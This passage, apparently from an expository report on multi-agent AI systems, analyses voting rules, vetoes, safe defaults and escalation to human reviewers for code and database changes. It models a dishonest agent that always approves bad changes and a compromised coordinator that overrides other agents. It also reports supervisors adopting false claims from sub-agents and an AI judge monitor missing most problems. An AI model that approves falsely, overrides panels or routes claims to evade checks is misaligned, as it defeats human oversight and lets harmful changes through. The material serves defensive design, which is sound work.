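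Dropping a source that two others contradict works in the scout test because the other three sources are honest and accurate. Among real reviewers, two can miss the same flaw, and this policy would then drop the only one that saw it. In the hidden-profile test, groups failed because they gave too little weight to what a single member knew. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical fixes one of these problems and worsens the other.

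A lone dissent is also weak evidence of dishonesty. When five honest reviewers from the running example judge a good change, exactly one of them objects 41% of the time. A company that lowered a reviewer's weight after every such objection would soon penalise all five and teach them only to agree. It should instead look at how often a reviewer's objections turn out to be wrong when checked.

In code review, the two errors aren't equally harmful, which suggests a compromise. A company can stop counting a suspect reviewer's approvals but still investigate any flaw the reviewer reports in a specific line of code, because whether the flaw exists doesn't depend on who reported it.

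### One bad agent in different positions

The table shows how many bad changes the company accepts when one agent always approves, by that agent's position. The specialist is the security reviewer from the section on weights. The rule requires approval from this reviewer and three of the other four. For the discussion, the table assumes that the bad agent also talks a third of the objectors into approving, which is about the rate at which agents gave up correct answers when everyone talked to everyone. That rate comes from questions about common sense and choosing tools, so it is only a guess for code.

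| Position of the bad agent | All agents honest | One always approves |
|---|---|---|
| One of five voters, majority | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| One of five voters, four approvals needed | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Specialist with a heavily weighted vote | 0.25% | 5.1% |
| One of five in a discussion, then a majority vote | 10.4% | 68.8% |
| One of five in a discussion, four approvals needed | 1.6% | 31.3% |
| Supervisor that can only block what a majority approves | 2.6% | 10.4% |
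| Supervisor that can overrule the reviewers | 25% | 100% |

The specialist's dishonesty multiplies false acceptances by 20, but the other reviewers still catch most bad changes because the specialist can't approve one alone. If its weight were large enough to outvote everyone else, it could let any change through. A supervisor that can only block changes can't approve one alone either, so at worst the company loses the extra protection and is left with the majority vote.

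A supervisor often controls more than the final decision. *MADBench* (2026) tested groups with a compromised coordinating agent, which assigned the tasks, combined the answers and operated the tools. The coordinator could easily override the other agents' recommendations. Even a perfect voting rule among the reviewers doesn't help if the agent that carries out the decision can ignore it. The company should let ordinary software count the votes and release the code.

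An honest supervisor can also pass on a dishonest worker's claim. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false claim sent as a message by another agent, but adopted the same claim when a sub-agent returned it as a task result. The effect was larger when the sub-agent was much weaker than the supervisor, and almost vanished when the two were equally strong. Capable models resisted a fixed false claim if they could see either its source or the reasoning behind it. A company that uses cheap models to gather facts for a stronger supervisor should therefore have them return the supporting passage or line of code with each claim.

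## Stopping, vetoing and asking a person

A company doesn't have to let its agents settle every disagreement. It can leave things as they are, give one checking agent the power to block an action (a veto), or pass the case to a person (escalation). All three reduce false acceptances but cause delay.

### Safe defaults

Nuclear engineers faced this choice long before AI developers did. Because sensors sometimes fail, reactor protection systems use several sensor channels. *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis* describes the usual rule of shutting the reactor down when two of three channels, or two of four, detect a dangerous condition. Suppose each of three channels independently misses 1% of dangerous conditions and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. If one alarm were enough, the system would shut down in about 3% of safe conditions. If all three channels had to agree, it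 would miss about 3% of dangerous ones. Requiring two of the three would reduce both error rates to about 0.03%.

Faults also count as votes to stop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that most failed sensors behave as if they had detected danger. A company does the same when it counts an unreadable reply as a rejection. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that stopped although only one of three controllers had failed. Two-out-of-three voting normally tolerates one failure, but only while the controllers stay synchronised and communicate reliably. Likewise, a program that can't tell whether it has received every reviewer's vote shouldn't release the code.

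Stopping helps only if the system has a safe state to stop in. Koshy, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a plant that lost two of its power supplies for 22 minutes. A design error then left relief valves open, which reduced the cooling available to the core.

For most code changes, the safe default is to keep the version already running. But if a change fixes a flaw that attackers are using, keeping the current version is dangerous, and switching off the affected feature may be a better default. Halfway through a database migration, neither stopping nor continuing may be safe without a backup. A company therefore has to choose a default for each kind of action in advance. That default should also apply when a reviewer misses the deadline, so that a change isn't approved just because the reviewer was too busy to reply.

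### When a veto is worth having

Suppose a panel accepts a share G of good changes and B of bad ones, and a checking agent can then block changes but not approve any. If it blocks a share g of the accepted good changes and b of the accepted bad ones, the veto reduces the expected loss when

κ × B × b > G × g,

where κ again reflects both how common bad changes are and how much harm they do.

A majority of the five code reviewers approves 94.2% of good changes (G) and 10.4% of bad ones (B). The blocking supervisor from the earlier example, which was as accurate as one reviewer, blocks 20% of good changes (g) and 75% of bad ones (b), so its veto is worthwhile only if κ is above about 2.4. An automatic test that blocks 1% of good changes and 40% of bad ones is worthwhile once κ is above 0.23. Unless bad changes do great harm, it is therefore more important that an agent with a veto rarely blocks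 good changes than that it catches most bad ones.

A veto's safety also depends on what it blocks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws, run by one person, in which agents could dismiss a reported flaw. This kept out false reports, but the system depended on a person to restore real flaws the agents had wrongly dismissed. Dismissing a report of a real flaw leaves the flaw in place, so this veto was not a safe default. Agents also agreed unanimously on a wrong finding at least three times.

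### How many cases reach a person

If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, they all agree in 33% of cases (0.8^5 + 0.2^5), so a company that refers every case with any dissent sends 67% to people. Three-to-two splits make up 26% of cases. If the company refers only those, it accepts a wrong answer when four or five agents are wrong. This happens in 0.67% of all cases, or 0.9% of the cases it doesn't refer.

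The table compares this with agents whose errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, using Li and Hai's model.

| Cases referred to people | Share referred, independent errors | Errors in the rest | Share referred, correlated errors | Errors in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.8% | 0% | 16% |
| Three-to-two splits | 26% | 0.9% | 18% | 11% |
| Any dissent | 67% | 0.1% | 41% | 6% |

Correlation makes the agents disagree less, so they refer fewer cases to people, but far more of the unreviewed answers are wrong. A company that tracks only its referral rate could mistake the drop for an improvement.

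Referral also takes people's time. If 1,000 cases arrive each week and each review takes 20 minutes, referring every case with any dissent takes 224 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. Referring only three-to-two splits takes 85 hours. People also don't always give the right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines ratings of code summaries and of messages describing code changes, and human raters disagree on these too.

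### Why large panels nearly always look divided

A company might hope that a larger panel would refer fewer cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that the opposite happens if people see every split. They call dissent visible when each side has at least two votes. If K independent agents are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of visible dissent is

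1 − p^(K−1) × (K × q + p) − q^(K−1) × (K × p + q).

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one agent is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. Both approach zero as the panel grows, so visible dissent becomes almost certain even as the majority becomes more reliable. When each agent is 80% accurate, visible dissent occurs in 26% of cases with five agents, 68% with eleven and 94% with twenty-one, although the majority of the twenty-one is right 99.9% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, twenty agents show visible dissent in about 61% of cases.

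Sasahara and colleagues also compare how fast the probabilities of a correct majority and a visible split rise as agents are added. If each agent is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, the split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 agents if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60%. This comparison doesn't show when to refer a case to a person, because a split panel can still have a correct majority.

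The size of the lead is a better trigger for asking a person than the number of dissenters, because only the lead affects the odds that the majority is right, as in Wald's test. If 21 independent agents with 80% accuracy refer a case only when the lead is a single vote, people receive about 0.4% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues make an exception when a minority warns of a serious risk. The system should then keep the warning visible even when it presents the majority's answer.

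### Errors that nobody disputes

A rule that refers cases to a person only when agents disagree will miss any error that every agent makes. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with two conventional classifiers that sorted 82,332 network traffic records by severity. When the classifiers disagreed, the system took the more severe verdict, which removed 93% of the underestimated threats in disputed cases. Both classifiers had agreed on 90.6% of the underestimates that remained.

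Improving one classifier raised the share of underestimated threats slightly, from 1.83% to 2.18%, because the pair disagreed less often and so the severe verdict prevailed less often. McDonnell and colleagues then added a second trigger, which sent a record to an analyst if both classifiers called it normal but their probabilities left some doubt. This flagged 6.8% of records and reduced underestimates to 1.7%, assuming that analysts never erred. But this more cautious system labeled only 73.6% of records exactly right, compared with 80.8% when the system averaged the two classifiers' probabilities.

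Engineers have a similar problem with software in reactor protection systems. According to a report for the NRC, they could once assume that shared failures came from slow processes such as corrosion, but software makes this assumption unsafe.

Evidence from outside the panel can expose a shared error. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small open-weight models judge short factual claims, half of which contained a wrong number. They then let the same models check some of the claims against a trusted text. Each run had 300 claims, so having all three models check every claim took 900 model calls.

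| What the models checked | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims on which they disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Claims that the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the claims that the three models disagreed on removed every false claim except those that all three had accepted. Checking the claims that the panel accepted cost only 8% more and removed those too, but it could not recover true claims that the panel had rejected. These are best-case results because the trusted texts directly contradicted the false claims. When a weak search method supplied evidence for scientific claims, checking accepted claims cut false acceptances from 21.1% to 2.1%, but also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to 32.6%.

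A person can do less checking by auditing unanimous approvals at random. Inspecting 10% of them catches at most 10% of the errors the agents share, so the audit is mainly useful for measuring how common those errors are. If 2% of approved changes are bad, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one.

A fault that an agent notices must also reach somebody. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that monitored a customer transaction agent in real use. The judge's alarm flagged fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems that a full human review found. The judge had often noticed the problems, but its form had no category for them, and the alarm didn't use the form anyway.

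### Refer on the first votes

After agents discuss a question, their agreement can be almost useless for deciding whether to refer it to a person. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered medical exam questions separately, read a summary of one another's analyses and answered again. The researchers measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Agreement scored 62 to 69 before the agents read the summary and 54 to 57 afterwards.

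When agents using Qwen3-32B answered US licensing questions, 16.7% of their final answers were wrong. Referring the 20% of questions with the least agreement to a person reduced the error rate on the rest to 10.2% if the system used the agents' first votes, but only to 15.5% if it used their votes after discussion.

An agent that disagreed with the other two adopted their answer almost as often when its own was right (59% to 72% of cases) as when it was wrong (63% to 78%). In a simulation where only wrong dissenters gave in, agreement kept most of its value as a signal. Since real agents can't be relied on to do that, the system should record the first votes and use them to decide when to refer a question to a person. Skipping the discussion when the first votes were unanimous also saved 2 to 4.5 of the nine model calls per question and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

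For questions of judgement, the agents' reasons can help decide which cases to send to a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five agents different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had them decide whether to remove each of 1,000 social media comments. They compared the agents' reasons as well as their votes. Similar reasons with opposite verdicts suggest that the agents understood a comment the same way but valued different things.

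This method scored 0.72 at identifying the comments that divided human raters most, a modest gain over the 0.66 scored using the votes alone. Chance would score 0.5. The test measured disagreement among people, so it doesn't show that the method finds wrong decisions.

### Referral with a guarantee

A company may want to promise that no more than, say, 10% of automatic decisions are wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold that supports such a promise:

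1. People and an AI judge assess the same sample of cases, and the system records the judge's confidence in each verdict.
2. The system starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge disagreed with most of the people on cases above it.
3. From this count, it calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step while that rate stays within the permitted limit, and keeps the last threshold that passes.

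The judge decides new cases above the threshold and refers the rest to a stronger model or a person. In a test on text summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people, with at most a 10% chance of missing it because of an unlucky sample. A chain of three models from 2023 and 2024 met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs and decided 55.7% of cases. When the researchers used the observed error rate with GPT-4, without allowing for chance, they met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

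Promising a lower error rate requires more checked cases. If the judge makes no errors in n accepted cases, the highest plausible error rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted chance that the promise fails. With δ at 10%, promising an error rate of at most 10% requires 22 cases without an error, 1% requires 230 and 0.1% requires 2,302. Few companies will have that many checked examples of a rare and dangerous action.

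Later methods extend the idea. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge search for evidence before abstaining. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) covers several judges that vote together.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied a related method to three models that discussed exam questions. The system averaged the models' probabilities and kept every answer above a calibrated threshold. If one answer remained, the system acted on it, and if several remained, a person chose among them. With a target of keeping the correct answer at least 95% of the time, the system flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the models had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer, leaving about 106 that nobody would review. Simpler probability thresholds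 caught about as many, but without guaranteeing the 95% target.

The guarantee is that the correct answer is usually among those kept, averaged over all questions, so a single remaining answer can still be wrong. Guarantees of this kind also require new cases to resemble the calibration sample, and they may no longer do so after a model upgrade or during a deliberate attack. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating its own statistical guarantees as certificates of correctness.

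### Overloaded reviewers and official guidance

Delay grows sharply as the number of cases approaches what reviewers can handle. Suppose a reviewer handles three cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random, a per hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from referral to decision is 1/(3 − a) hours. That is one hour if two cases arrive per hour, but ten hours if 2.9 do. Reviewers under this pressure may approve cases without reading them properly.

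The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published guidance on this in August 2026. In that report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the main recommendations on referral concern the reviewers' workload:

- Set a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When referrals exceed it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.
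- Let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. Send irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or low-confidence ones to people.
- Give reviewers the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo staged actions.
- Slip known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.
- Reserve some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

For groups of agents that vote, Reid and colleagues recommend having each agent give its first answer without seeing the others', varying the order in which agents contribute, and mixing models and prompts. The recommendations are sensible, and Nguyen and colleagues' results support the first one. But Reid and colleagues' report is a framework that doesn't test how well the measures work together, and companies don't have to follow it.

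### A design for an irreversible action

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 permanent changes to a customer database, of which 100 are bad, and κ is 10. The company could combine these methods as follows:

1. Ordinary software holds the password for the database and changes nothing without a recorded approval.
2. Five reviewers from different model families assess each proposal separately. The software stores their verdicts and reasons before any reviewer sees another's.
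3. The software tries the change on a copy of the database. If the result differs from what the proposal promised, the proposal goes back to its author, whatever the vote.
4. Four approvals pass a proposal, two or fewer send it back, and three make it disputed.
5. A security specialist can veto a proposal that has passed, but must name the harm it expects. The proposal then becomes disputed.
6. The reviewers discuss a disputed proposal for one round and may ask for another test. A failed test sends the proposal back, but no change of vote can approve it.
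7. A person decides the proposals that are still disputed, with the first verdicts and the test results to hand. If nobody decides, the database stays as it is.

Assume that the trial on a copy stops 60% of bad proposals and 2% of good ones, and that the error rates of the reviewers and the specialist are unchanged. Fewer bad proposals remain after the trial, which lowers κ to about 4, and four approvals is still the best threshold for independent reviewers. The table shows how many proposals can still be approved automatically after each step.

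| Step | Good proposals, of 900 | Bad proposals, of 100, if reviewers err independently | Bad proposals if reviewers' latent correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on a copy | 882 | 40 | 40 |
| Four approvals | 650 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Specialist's veto | 585 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the vote removes far fewer bad proposals, so the trial and the veto matter more. These figures assume that the trial and the specialist don't share the reviewers' blind spots. If the specialist approved every bad proposal that the reviewers approved, nearly five would get through. The specialist should therefore look at different evidence, such as records of who has used the data.

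The trial needs a realistic copy of the database and sends back 18 good proposals. The private verdicts require five model calls per proposal but add little time, because the reviewers can work in parallel. If the reviewers err independently, the threshold and the veto leave about 250 proposals in dispute, of which only four are bad. Discussion can therefore remove very few cases from human review. It might shorten each review by narrowing the dispute, but it adds another round of model calls and some delay.

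At 20 minutes each, 250 reviews take 83 hours. If people decide correctly 95% of the time, they approve 233 of the disputed good proposals and about 0.2 bad ones. With independent reviewers, the automatic path lets through fewer bad proposals than people do, which is a good reason to test the people too. The company could also have a person inspect a random 5% of the automatic approvals before the changes run, which adds about 29 reviews.

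Making the action reversible may be cheaper. If the company can keep a protected backup for a month, a false acceptance does less harm, so κ falls and fewer proposals need to go to a person.
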